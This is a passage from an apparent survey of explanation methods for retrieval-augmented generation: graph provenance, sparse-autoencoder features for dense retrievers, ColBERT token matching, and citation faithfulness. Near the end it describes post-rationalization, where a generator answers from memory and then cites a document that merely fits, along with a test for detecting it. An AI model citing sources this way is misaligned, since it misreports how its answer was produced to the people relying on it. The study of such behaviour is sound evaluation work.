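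GraphRAG divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and a language model summarizes each one. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), summaries of large communities draw on the summaries of smaller ones when the underlying material is too long. GraphRAG therefore has the same problem as TagRAG, although graph systems commonly link summaries to entities and entities to passages.

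A subgraph shows what the generator received, but not how it arrived at its answer. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, avoid this gap by doing without a generator. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the result of the query is the answer. The database also records which triples it used. For a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*, it returns "Lebanese" with the record

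id₁ ⊗ id₂

One identifier stands for the triple that names the director, Borhane Alaouié, and the other for the triple that gives his nationality. The symbol ⊗ means the answer needed both triples, while a plus sign would separate alternatives. Each identifier leads to the exact words in the source.

El Amrani and Galárraga obtained a complete trace for 311 of 400 multi-step test questions. The conditions were favourable, because the language model built each graph only from passages known to be relevant and had the expected answer while it built the graph and wrote the query.

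Some of the traces reveal mistakes that a reader couldn't detect from the answers alone, because the answers are correct. Asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answered India, but the trace leads to a sentence in which "Indian" describes the film, not the director. Asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, the system correctly answered 1986. It used two true facts, but never established that the company in question had published the game.

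### Subgraphs too large to read

Even a few long documents can produce a large graph. In tests by Tao and colleagues, GraphRAG extracted 29,803 entities and 27,598 relations from ten long computer science documents. A retrieved subgraph is much smaller, but it may still contain many edges unrelated to the question, especially if the system retrieves whole neighbourhoods.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five RAG experts for *XGraphRAG*, and all five found it difficult to trace a result back through the many steps of a graph system. Building and searching a graph can take thousands of calls to a language model, and one expert felt "overwhelmed and lost in the sea of LLM calls".

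Two studies outside RAG suggest that size is the main obstacle to inspecting a graph. *Graphionale* (2026) tested diagrams of the reasons language models give for their answers. Participants found diagrams with many nodes overwhelming and preferred structured text. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), 60 people compared text and subgraph explanations of predictions made by another kind of model, and chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. They showed no significant preference on one of the five questions, where the subgraph was deliberately small and simple.

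The generator doesn't seem to need a large subgraph either. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports 30,841 trials in which accuracy depended on whether the prompt contained the chain of facts leading to the answer. Adding other triples, up to a total of two hundred, made no measurable difference. A designer could therefore send the generator only that chain and show the reader the same chain.

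Finding the chain is difficult. A system that keeps only a few paths can miss an answer that depends on more of the graph. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that when an AI agent explores the graph step by step, nodes it visits but doesn't cite can still influence the answer.

Another remedy is to condense the graph for the reader. The tool in *Semantic Bundling* (2026) replaces part of a graph with a short summary. Users can click a sentence to see the triples behind it, then open the source documents. TagRAG lacks these pointers. However, the tool has to match each triple to the sentence it supports best, and it may pick the wrong one.

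### Errors behind correct answers

Language models now build many of these graphs and make mistakes. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues object that in systems such as GraphRAG, nobody notices an extraction or retrieval failure until it produces a wrong answer. Suppose one document calls the director of *Interstellar* "Chris Nolan" and the software creates a second node for him. The graph then no longer connects the two films. The generator may well still answer that they have the same director, because it learned during training who directed them.

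Their framework, TRIAGE, checks each stage separately without needing reference answers. In this example, it would first check whether both films are in the graph, then whether the system retrieved them, and then whether a path connects them. The third check fails, which suggests repairing the graph by merging the two Nolan nodes. These three checks can run before the generator writes anything, and two more compare the finished answer with the subgraph.

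TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues tried the retrieval checks on 96 artificial questions of the form "How are X and Y related?", running each question with five retrieval methods. The table groups the 480 runs by how many of the question's entities the system retrieved.

| Entities retrieved | Runs | Needed evidence retrieved | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 70 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
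| At least half, but not all | 165 | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 245 | 98.4% | 91.4% |

When any entity was missing, the system failed to retrieve the needed evidence more than half the time, yet about 82% of the answers were correct. Judging the system only by its answers would have hidden most of those failures. The test used one small graph and template questions, so the rates may be quite different with other graphs or questions. It also covered only retrieval, not TRIAGE's checks on extraction.

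A check for connections does not detect false ones. The mistaken triple about the director of *Meesaya Murukku* would pass it, as well as a check that every triple has a source passage. TRIAGE includes a stricter check, in which a second model judges whether the passage supports the triple. This might catch the mistake if the second model interprets the sentence correctly.

Wang and colleagues built XGraphRAG, a visual tool for tracing an answer back through the graph and the individual model calls to the original text. The user first compares the system's answer with a known correct one, then looks for the cause of any discrepancy. This helps developers who have a set of test questions, but it gives them no reason to investigate an answer that is right by luck.

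### Marking where the evidence ends

A correct graph can still come with an incomplete explanation. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags company announcements if the share price moved by at least 2% or trading volume was unusually high. The original version could flag an announcement because of high trading volume but show the user only the price change. A user who saw a 1% change, for example, would conclude that the system had made a mistake.

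OntoKG-EQ tests the condition on three sets of data: everything in the graph, the data the system lists as support, and the data it delivers to the user. Each test returns true, false or unknown, and cannot use another set to fill in a missing number. If the condition is true in the graph but unknown in the delivered data, the explanation has left out data needed to check it. The audit found sufficient evidence for 19 of the 21 original findings. The other two lacked the volume figure, and after a repair all 21 passed.

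Nasir and colleagues also applied the audit to hospital waiting times in England for August 2026. Of 533 providers, 91 met a 92% threshold and 441 did not. The remaining provider had no data, and the system reported it as unavailable instead of counting it as zero.

A similar audit would have flagged Hypercube-RAG's Melbourne Beach table, in which the printed labels don't account for the third document. But OntoKG-EQ only handles numerical conditions that someone has written in advance, and most language model answers don't come with any. It also cannot check whether the numbers are right, and Nasir and colleagues have not tested whether it helps human auditors.

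### Flat labels, paths and graphs compared

Of these structures, only graphs show how the things in a question are related, but they make explanations longer and give a model more chances to misread the text. How easily a reader can get back to the source depends less on the structure than on whether the system kept its pointers to the source and whether the generator worked from summaries.

| Structure | Size of the explanation | Way back to the source |
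|---|---|---|
| Flat labels (Hypercube-RAG) | A few labels per document | Open the document and find the sentence |
| Category path (HyPE) | One line per document | Open the document; the path may not be why the model chose it |
| Tag chain (TagRAG) | A few tag names and their summaries | Through summaries and keyword descriptions, without stored pointers |
| Community summaries (GraphRAG) | One or more summaries | Through summaries and entities to passages, if the system kept the references |
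| Subgraph (LightRAG, PathRAG) | From two triples to hundreds | From each triple to its sentence, if the system kept the pointer |

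## The view that dense retrieval can be explained afterwards

On the second view, the reasons for a dense ranking can be found even though the positions of an embedding have no names. A system can rank passages by their embeddings as usual, and other software can then name what the embeddings had in common.

Breaking down a similarity score position by position gives an arbitrary result. Rotating all the vectors in a collection together changes the numbers in them but leaves their lengths, dot products and rankings the same. In the earlier example, the question (3, 4) and the passage (4, 3) had a dot product of 24, with each position contributing 12. A rotation that turns the question into (5, 0) turns the passage into (4.8, −1.4). The dot product is still 24, but the first position now contributes all of it. Neither version is more correct, so neither set of contributions can count as the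 reason for the score.

Park and colleagues therefore look for meaning in directions other than the positions. They also tested how meaningful each position is by itself. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the nine passages with the highest values at that position and one "intruder" that did not activate it. The model found the intruder 46% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the positions have some meaning. For the features that Park and colleagues extracted, the model found the intruder 86% of the time.

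### Turning embeddings into features

The method rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information. A network may hold many more concepts than it has positions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Any one passage involves only a few concepts, so its embedding should be close to a sum of a few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find them. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

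z = BatchTopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here h is the embedding, with 768 numbers, and z is a list of 24,576 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features, an average of k per text. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the W and b values to reduce the loss

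L = |h − ĥ|² + λ L_aux

The first term is the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second keeps features from falling permanently out of use. Park and colleagues trained their autoencoder on embeddings from SimLM, a dense retriever, using the 8.8 million passages and half a million questions in MS MARCO. Training took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

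This procedure produces features without names. Park and colleagues label each feature afterwards by showing GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activate it most strongly and asking for a description of at most eight words. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature has the description "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and a strength of 5.80. The next features, about income and the fashions of the period, have strengths of about 1.6.

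These strengths are corrected for rarity in the same way that BM25 weights words. Without the correction, the 1960s feature has a strength of only 0.90, compared with 4.94 for "Definitions and concept distinctions in text". The definitions feature is active in so many passages that the correction reduces it to zero. The corrected list is much easier to read, but SimLM's own score contains no such correction, so the list does not rank the features by how much they contributed to the score. This may matter little to someone who asks why one passage outranks another, provided the definitions feature is about equally strong in both.

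### What the reconstruction leaves out

The features describe the reconstruction, which differs from the original embedding. To find out how much this matters, Park and colleagues ran the search again with reconstructed embeddings. They measured MRR@10, which gives each question 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place, then averages the points across questions. The table also gives the share of variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction missed, and how often GPT-4.1 mini found the intruder.

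| Active features (k) | Variation missed | MRR@10 | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | – | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Using more active features reproduces the retriever more accurately but makes each feature harder to interpret. For their descriptions, Park and colleagues used the version with 32 active features, which loses a fifth of the original MRR@10. The rankings as a whole are better preserved, with rank correlations of about 0.93 between the original and reconstructed lists. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 paper, reports that autoencoders also largely preserve the retrieval behaviour of a newer model, Qwen-Embed.

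Even a perfect reconstruction would not reduce the score to a list of shared features. Leaving out the constant, the dot product of two reconstructions is

q̂ · d̂ = Σ zᵢ(q) zⱼ(d) (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over every pair of features i and j

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The pairs with i = j are the shared features. The other pairs would drop out only if the directions were at right angles to each other, and a space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 such directions, not 24,576. A feature for kidney stones and one for kidney disease probably point in similar directions. A question with the first would then raise the score of a passage with the second, although the list of shared features would be empty.

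### What people can do with the descriptions

Park and colleagues recruited six graduate students in machine learning for two tests. In the first, a student saw the features of one passage, with their strengths, and had to find that passage among ten. The students succeeded for 94.3% of 600 passages. The task was fairly easy because the other nine passages were random. In the printed example, the top feature is about the forehead, and only one passage mentions a forehead. The others cover topics such as volcanoes, pizza calories and a video game.

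The second test is closer to inspecting a ranking. The students received a question, two passages and the features of all three texts, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. The results covered 600 pairs:

| Pair of passages | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both in the top 1,000 | 90.3% |
| Two relevant passages, only one in the top 1,000 | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage in the top 1,000 and a relevant one outside it | 92.1% |

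Park and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people predict the model's behaviour more accurately. But they report no control group that worked without the descriptions, so the figures can only be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The students could read the passages, and a person can often guess from the text alone which of two passages a good search engine would prefer.

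The last row is the best evidence that the features helped. In those pairs SimLM had preferred the passage not marked as relevant, so a student who simply chose the better answer would often have been wrong. (Some unmarked passages may be relevant too, which would weaken this.)

Even there, the verbal descriptions may not have been what helped the students. Their sheets highlighted the features that a passage shared with the question. In a printed example about the weather in Jamaica, the first passage shares one of the listed features with the question and the second shares three. The strongest feature, about a tropical climate, has a strength of 3.65 in the first passage and 9.29 in the second. A student could choose the second passage from the highlights and numbers without understanding the descriptions. A good control would therefore need one group that saw no features and another that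 saw the right numbers with shuffled descriptions.

Park and colleagues also use the features to diagnose a failed search for "which pathogen depends on living cells". The right passage explains that viruses need a living host, but SimLM left it out of the top 1,000 and ranked a passage about immune defences near the top. Park and colleagues attribute this to a feature about the immune system that only the wrong passage shares with the question.

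The paper's numbers do not support this. Multiplying the printed strengths of each shared feature and adding the products gives 29.4 for the wrong passage and 34.5 for the right one, which shares the features for pathogens and for "living". Features too weak to be listed, the rarity correction, or overlaps between different features might reverse the order, but the printed explanation would still lead a reader to predict the wrong ranking.

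### An index of discovered features

Features can do more than describe a ranking. Park and colleagues also build a search system, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), that ranks by them. It files each passage under its strongest features, just as an inverted index files passages under words, and scores it with a version of BM25:

s(q, d) = Σ f_q(i) × f_d(i) × idf(i), summed over the features i that q and d share

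Here f_q(i) and f_d(i) are the strengths of feature i in the question and the passage. These strengths are adjusted so that very high values count for less, with a further correction for how much is active in the whole passage. The factor idf(i) is larger for rare features.

A list of shared features now accounts for the whole score, with no reconstruction error or overlaps. In this respect CL-SR is a labelled index. It differs from Hypercube-RAG in where the labels come from, because its features are learned during training and a language model names them later. The encoder that produces the feature strengths remains opaque, but so does the language model that assigns labels to documents in Hypercube-RAG.

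Discovered features can also match a question to a passage that uses different words. For a question about when the "womb" rises in pregnancy, the passage with the answer uses "uterus" instead. BM25 missed the passage, while CL-SR found it through features for uterine anatomy, pregnancy milestones and growth. In another case, CL-SR correctly took "fall" to mean autumn. Two of the features behind that match are described as "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" and "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends". A reader cannot tell from the first description which meaning the system matched, and the second seems to combine two topics.

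The next table compares CL-SR with three other methods. SPLADE, which also ranks by a sparse list, is the version not trained from stronger models. TREC 2019 and TREC 2020 are small sets of carefully judged questions, scored with nDCG@10. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. The mismatch column gives MRR@10 on 988 MS MARCO questions for which BM25 did not find the right passage in its top 1,000, so BM25 scores zero there.

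| Method | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Mismatches | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.106 | 2.6 GB |
| CL-SR, 23 features per passage | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.124 | 0.57 GB |
| CL-SR, 65 features per passage | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.143 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 0.185 | 26.0 GB |

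CL-SR scores far higher than BM25 and needs a small fraction of SimLM's storage. But its MRR@10 is a tenth lower than SimLM's on MS MARCO and almost a quarter lower on the mismatches, where Park and colleagues describe the larger version as on par with SimLM. They also leave out newer versions of SPLADE because, they say, those versions' gains come from more elaborate training.

The loss in accuracy can be avoided. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply an autoencoder to the embedding of each token (a word or part of a word), before the retriever condenses the text into one vector. They train it on ordinary web text, with no examples of relevant passages, and rank with BM25 over the resulting vocabulary of 32,768 features. This raised average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a suite of 15 retrieval datasets, from 0.415 to 0.474 for the retriever Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for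 the stronger Nomic. SPLADE-v3 scored 0.502 and the older SPLADE 0.450.

A more extreme case is LIMIT, a benchmark of simple questions that exposes the limits of representing each text as a single vector. Contriever found 2.1% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and 41.4% when it ranked by features, compared with 94.4% for BM25.

Clavié and colleagues object that Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection. Their own system comes much closer to offering a readable record without any trade-off, but they did not test the record on readers. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the features into three types. About a third correspond to a particular word, such as "bridge", a tenth to a narrow idea, such as buying, and the rest to a broad topic, such as software development. A shared topic gives an inspector much less information than a label like "Tropical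 Storm Fay".

### Readable names that mislead

SPLADE seems to avoid the problem of naming features, because its features are words. For each word j in a language model's vocabulary, it gives a text the weight

wⱼ = max log(1 + ReLU(sᵢⱼ)), over the positions i in the text

where sᵢⱼ is the score that the language model gives word j at position i, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. A passage about a "villain" can thus receive a weight for "bad", even if that word doesn't occur in it. The score of a passage is the sum of the products of its weights and the question's.

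The words in such a list are readable but may not mean what they appear to mean. *SPRINT*, a 2023 toolkit for testing such retrievers, shows that most of the tokens in SPLADEv2's lists are additions that often don't appear in the text. Some have no evident connection with it. In *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026), removing these unrelated words made retrieval on MS MARCO substantially worse, especially for SPLADE-v3. Training had apparently given the words uses other than their ordinary meanings. A match record for SPLADE would list them correctly and still mislead a reader who assumed those ordinary meanings. *Understanding Wacky Weights* also reports that a stricter penalty on long lists makes the words more meaningful.

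The descriptions of autoencoder features have a different weakness, because a language model infers each one from a handful of texts. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, measured how well such descriptions predict a feature's activity. They trained autoencoders on medical embeddings at the French company Doctolib, had a small medical language model describe the features, and asked the same model whether each feature would be active in new texts. Its estimates correlated with the actual activity at 0.44 on the training collection and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five others.

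Human experts did much better. The average judgement of five medical experts was right for 27 of 30 passages. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of 3,072, so the result doesn't show how good a typical description is.

Their system ranks by the features themselves, so each shared feature's contribution is a simple product. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the system ranks passage A, which answers the question, first. It ranks passage B, a study of another disease in which some patients had kidney stones, sixth. The table gives the strengths of the four features that most separate the passages, with each feature's contribution to the score in brackets.

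| Feature | Question | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 (0.299) | 0.317 (0.184) |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 (0.244) | 0.340 (0.171) |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 (0.020) | 0.270 (0.069) |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 (0.031) | 0 (0) |
| All four | – | (0.594) | (0.424) |

This table is a better record than the Melbourne Beach one because it shows how much each match counted, and a reader can check the addition. The four features make up about three-quarters of each passage's total. The table also shows that the last feature is badly named. Neither the question nor the printed extract from passage A concerns a pandemic, so the feature probably responds to "impact" more generally.

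A second example shows how features can help diagnose a failed search. The question asks which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, helped by the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance, although its "infant health" feature had a strength of zero. The right passage lists the tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". A developer can see from the features that the system gave too little weight to the patients' age, which a similarity score alone would not reveal.

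With 64 active features per text, the system scored an nDCG@10 of 57.1 out of 100 on new questions from the training collection, up from 53.1 for the original embeddings from the general-purpose model BGE. It scored lower than the original embeddings on all five other collections, for example 68.8 compared with 77.2 on MIRIAD, a set of questions about medical articles. The gain comes from training on relevant pairs, since a version without the limit on active features scored even higher on the training collection, at 61.9.

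### Whether the features belong to the retriever

Good descriptions do not show that a retriever itself uses the concepts described. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of this. The first used artificial vectors generated from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder, including the BatchTopK type that Park and colleagues use, recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

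Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the internal values of language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random settings. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did as well at making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A high score on such tests therefore doesn't show that training has found the model's own concepts. The study did not test retrievers, whose embeddings may behave differently.

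Their result matters less for CL-SR and *Latent Terms*, where the features determine the ranking regardless of where they came from. A record of shared features is then faithful to the ranking, and only the names given to the features are in doubt. The result matters more when the features serve to explain an ordinary dense ranking. They are then one of many possible ways to divide up the same score, and it takes further evidence to show that the division reflects what influenced the retriever.

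### Erasing and keeping features

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, look for that evidence by changing embeddings and measuring what happens to the score. They also try to obtain more specific features. An autoencoder may not pick up a document's purpose or the questions it answers, they argue, if these are only faintly present in its embedding. They therefore had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write three texts about each of 11,796 documents: a summary, a statement of its purpose and a set of questions with answers. Three small networks then learned to predict the embeddings of these texts from the embedding of the document alone:

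P(z) = Norm(A₂ tanh(A₁ z))

Here z is the document's embedding, A₁ and A₂ are matrices set by training, tanh squeezes each value between −1 and 1, and Norm scales the result to length 1. Cai and colleagues call the outputs "elicited views". The networks produce these views directly from the embedding, so no texts have to be generated for a new document. A single autoencoder then processes the question, the document and the three views, with 256 active features allowed per vector. The explanation is the set of features active in both the question and at least one of the document's four vectors.

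In Xetrieval's main example, the question is how, according to Karl Marx, capitalists make a profit if they sell goods at their real price, and the document discusses surplus value. A baseline modelled on the work of Park and colleagues gives two features shared by the question and the document, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval gives "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

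The second explanation is much more informative. But its last two features appear only in the elicited views. They are inactive in the document's original embedding, which the retriever used to compute its score. The networks that produce the views learned from DeepSeek-V3's texts, so the explanation may partly describe what a good summary of the document would contain.

To test whether the features matter to the actual score, Cai and colleagues edit the original embedding z_d in two ways:

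erase: z_d − Π(z_d − b)

keep: b + Π(z_d − b)

The operation Π extracts the part of a vector that lies along the directions of the chosen features, and b is the autoencoder's constant. For example, suppose b = 0, the question's vector is (1, 0), the document's vector is (3, 4) and the chosen feature's direction is (1, 0). The cosine between the question and the document is 0.6. Erasing the feature from the document leaves (0, 4), which reduces the cosine to 0. Keeping only the feature leaves (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1.

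On all seven datasets, which range from questions and dialogue to news and tweets, erasing the shared features lowered the similarity and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger for Xetrieval than for the baseline. Features active in the document but not shared with the question had the opposite effect.

These interventions are stronger evidence than any description test because they measure an effect on the retriever's score. The small example also shows their weakness. Erasing any direction close to the question's will lower the cosine, whatever its label, and features that are strongly active in the question tend to point in a similar direction to it. The unshared features are inactive in the question by definition, so random directions as close to the question as the shared features would have made a harder comparison.

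The comparison with the baseline is also less even than it looks. Cai and colleagues use the same number of features for both methods, but they take all of the baseline's shared features and only the strongest of Xetrieval's. They also erase or keep each set as a whole, so the results support the claim that the set influenced the score, but don't show that the feature labelled "Surplus value and capitalist profit" did.

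Another experiment comes closer to showing how features affect search results. For each dataset, Cai and colleagues used 30% of the questions to find the 256 or 1,024 features that most often matched in relevant pairs. For the remaining questions, they weakened or strengthened those features in embeddings rebuilt from features. Weakening them made retrieval worse on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved it, except on the tweets. This shows which features are useful for a dataset, but not why a particular document ranked first.

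Xetrieval's feature descriptions also matched the features' activity better than those of the baseline or an untrained autoencoder. The untrained autoencoder is probably easier to outperform than the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues used, because those hold some parts fixed but still train the rest.

### Too many features to read

Xetrieval represents each document with four vectors, each with 256 active features, so an explanation can draw on up to 1,024 document activations. The explanation includes only features that the question shares, but the printed examples list just three or four, presumably a selection of the shared features. A reader cannot tell whether the listed features account for most of the score or a small part of it.

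Bouchacourt and Brison do report this share. The four features they print for the question about retinoids make up 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the correct passage's score. Up to 60 other features account for the rest. The short list is still useful because it contains the features that differ most between the two passages, but it does not fully explain either score.

Longer lists of features bring in more noise. The passage about a forehead in the first student test is a set of health questions, including one about Restylane, a cosmetic filler. The features printed for it include sensible ones on medical treatment and swelling, but also one about llamas and one described as "Geographic and demographic data about Reston", perhaps because "Reston" looks like "Restylane". A reader has to guess whether such a feature reflects a quirk of the retriever, a fault of the autoencoder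 or a poor description.

Large subgraphs pose much the same dilemma, but here a designer has one more option. Where features determine the ranking, their contributions add up to the score, so the display could show the five largest contributions and the percentage of the score they cover. That percentage is harder to define for an ordinary dense score because the features overlap.

### Matching and highlighting words

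ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate embedding for every token, offers a more familiar kind of explanation. It compares each token of the question with every token of the passage, takes the highest similarity and adds up the results:

score(Q, D) = Σ max (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The maximum is over the passage's tokens j, and the sum is over the question's tokens i. A display could show that "guy" in the question about *The Lord of the Rings* matched "villain" in the passage, along with their similarity, and the similarities would add up exactly to the score. But each similarity is still a comparison of two unnamed vectors. Those vectors also depend on the surrounding words, so a token may match because of other words in the sentence.

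ColBERT's matches agree only moderately with what people consider relevant. Jarolím and Fajčík (*FGR-ColBERT*, 2026) had three people mark the relevant words in 140 passages. ColBERT scored 51.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines how much of the marked text a system finds with how much of its highlighting is correct. Jarolím and Fajčík then trained an extended version on highlights by Gemma 2, a language model about 245 times as large. The extended version scored 64.5 and Gemma 2 scored 62.8, a difference that may be due to chance. The extended version still found a relevant passage in the top 50 for 97.1% of questions, compared with 98% for the original.

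Jarolím and Fajčík correctly call this a measure of plausibility. The better highlights come from an additional network that transforms the embeddings, but the ranking still uses the original embeddings. The highlights may therefore be more convincing than ColBERT's own matches but reflect the ranking less accurately. Every training example contained something relevant, so the system also tends to highlight part of a passage even when nothing in it answers the question.

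Researchers can also explain a retriever from outside by fitting a simpler model to its results. *NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict ColBERT's behaviour from 26 traditional measures, using 9,650 MS MARCO questions with five passages each. The measures included the BM25 score, the number of shared words and the position of the first match. They explained about 28% of the variance in ColBERT's scores, but reproduced its rankings with an nDCG@5 of 0.99.

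Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement, was only 0.38, although the second figure suggests a nearly perfect copy. If there were no ties, this means the simpler model put about seven out of ten pairs of passages in the same order as ColBERT. It could get that result by always finding ColBERT's top passage and ordering the other four at random. The questions also suit word matching, because most ask for a short fact.

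The low share of explained variance has a partly harmless cause. The best predictors of the score were the rarity of the question's words and the question's length. Both are the same for all five passages, so they shift the scores of a whole list without affecting its order. Sukherman and colleagues warn that a good fit does not mean that ColBERT computes anything like BM25 internally. Their method is best at finding the questions on which the two disagree, which an inspector could then examine more closely.

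Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, derive keywords differently. They add two small networks to a dense retriever, one that adjusts the passages' embeddings to the question and one that adjusts the question's embedding to the collection. They then find the vocabulary words whose embeddings lie closest to the direction of each adjustment. For the question "What currency is used in Mexico?", the words for a relevant passage are "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico", and those for the question are "Mexican" and "Ridges". Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words are noise.

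The keywords also explain only the change in similarity, not the original score. The relevant passage had a similarity of 0.94 before the adjustment and 0.87 after it, but the keywords don't show why the retriever arrived at 0.94. The adjustments do improve retrieval, for example from 0.85 to 0.88 nDCG on MS MARCO with the retriever e5, but only a few examples support the explanations.

### Labelled, token-level and dense retrieval compared

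When features or labels determine the ranking, any loss of information affects the search results. An explanation added afterwards does not change the results, so the loss is in the explanation, where a user is less likely to notice it. The last column of the table gives the effect on retrieval accuracy.

| Method | What the reader sees | How its faithfulness was tested | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
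| Labelled index (Hypercube-RAG) | Labels that the question and document share | No test of single records; the main example does not follow from the stated rule | Little or none against dense retrieval in its designers' tests |
| Index of discovered features (CL-SR, *Latent Terms*) | Shared features with generated descriptions or types | The shared features add up to the score; the names need separate tests | A tenth of MRR@10 for Park and colleagues; none on average against two single-vector retrievers for Clavié and colleagues |
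| Token matching (ColBERT) | Pairs of tokens with similarities | The similarities add up to the score | None, since the matches are the ranking rule |
| Learned highlights (FGR-ColBERT) | Words marked as relevant | Only agreement with people, which measures plausibility | 98% to 97.1% of questions with a relevant passage in the top 50 |
| Traditional measures fitted to ColBERT (NEAT-IR) | The importance of BM25, shared words and so on | Fit to ColBERT's output: 28% of score variance, τ of 0.38 | None, since the ranking is unchanged |
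| Dense retrieval with feature descriptions | Described features and their strengths | People predicted 90% to 94% of rankings, with no control group | None to the ranking, but the features reproduce only 80% of its MRR@10 |
| Dense retrieval with elicited views (Xetrieval) | Shared features, some of them only in the views | Cai and colleagues erased and kept whole sets of features on seven datasets | None if the views serve only to explain |
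| Dense retrieval with adjusted embeddings (IMRNNs) | Keywords for the adjustment | A few examples | None; accuracy improves |

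## The view that a record of retrieval does not explain the answer

A system completes its match record before the generator writes anything. The record depends on the question, the index and the ranking rule. Replacing the generator with a different model might change the answer but would not change the record, so the record can't show what a particular generator did with the documents. The same is true of BM25's word scores and of a list of features from a sparse autoencoder. In systems such as MultiCube-RAG, where a language model also writes the intermediate questions, the record covers more of the process but still stops before the final answer.

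This matters more because the generator can answer from memory, using what it learned in training, as well as from the passages. If it writes "1791" in answer to the question about The Magic Flute, the match record is the same whether the year came from the passage or from memory.

Many systems try to close this gap with citations. The generator puts a number after a statement to point to one of the passages. If the number reliably marked the passage the generator had used, a reader could combine it with the match record and trace the answer back to the question.

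### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents and answers that the capital is Berlin. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, while Document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife.

The model may take the answer from document 1 and cite it, or it may produce the answer from memory and then cite document 1 because it fits. Wallat and colleagues call the latter post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, including the citation number. The difference shows only if the model cites the wrong document, for example by citing document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin".

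The definition that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues give in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of the study, has three conditions. A citation is faithful if:

- the cited document is one of those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the claim;
- the document had a causal influence on the claim.

The second condition is citation correctness, which most earlier evaluations measured. The cited document must support the whole claim, not just the words next to the citation number. In an answer about penguins, for instance, the number may follow the word "tallest", but the document has to support the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

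Some systems fail the third condition by design. They search for documents to cite only after the model has finished its answer, so the documents can't have influenced the answer. Citations that the model writes together with the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

Influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that are easier to test. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer doesn't change, the citations shouldn't change either.

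### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
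2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of another passage, in this case one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for those words.

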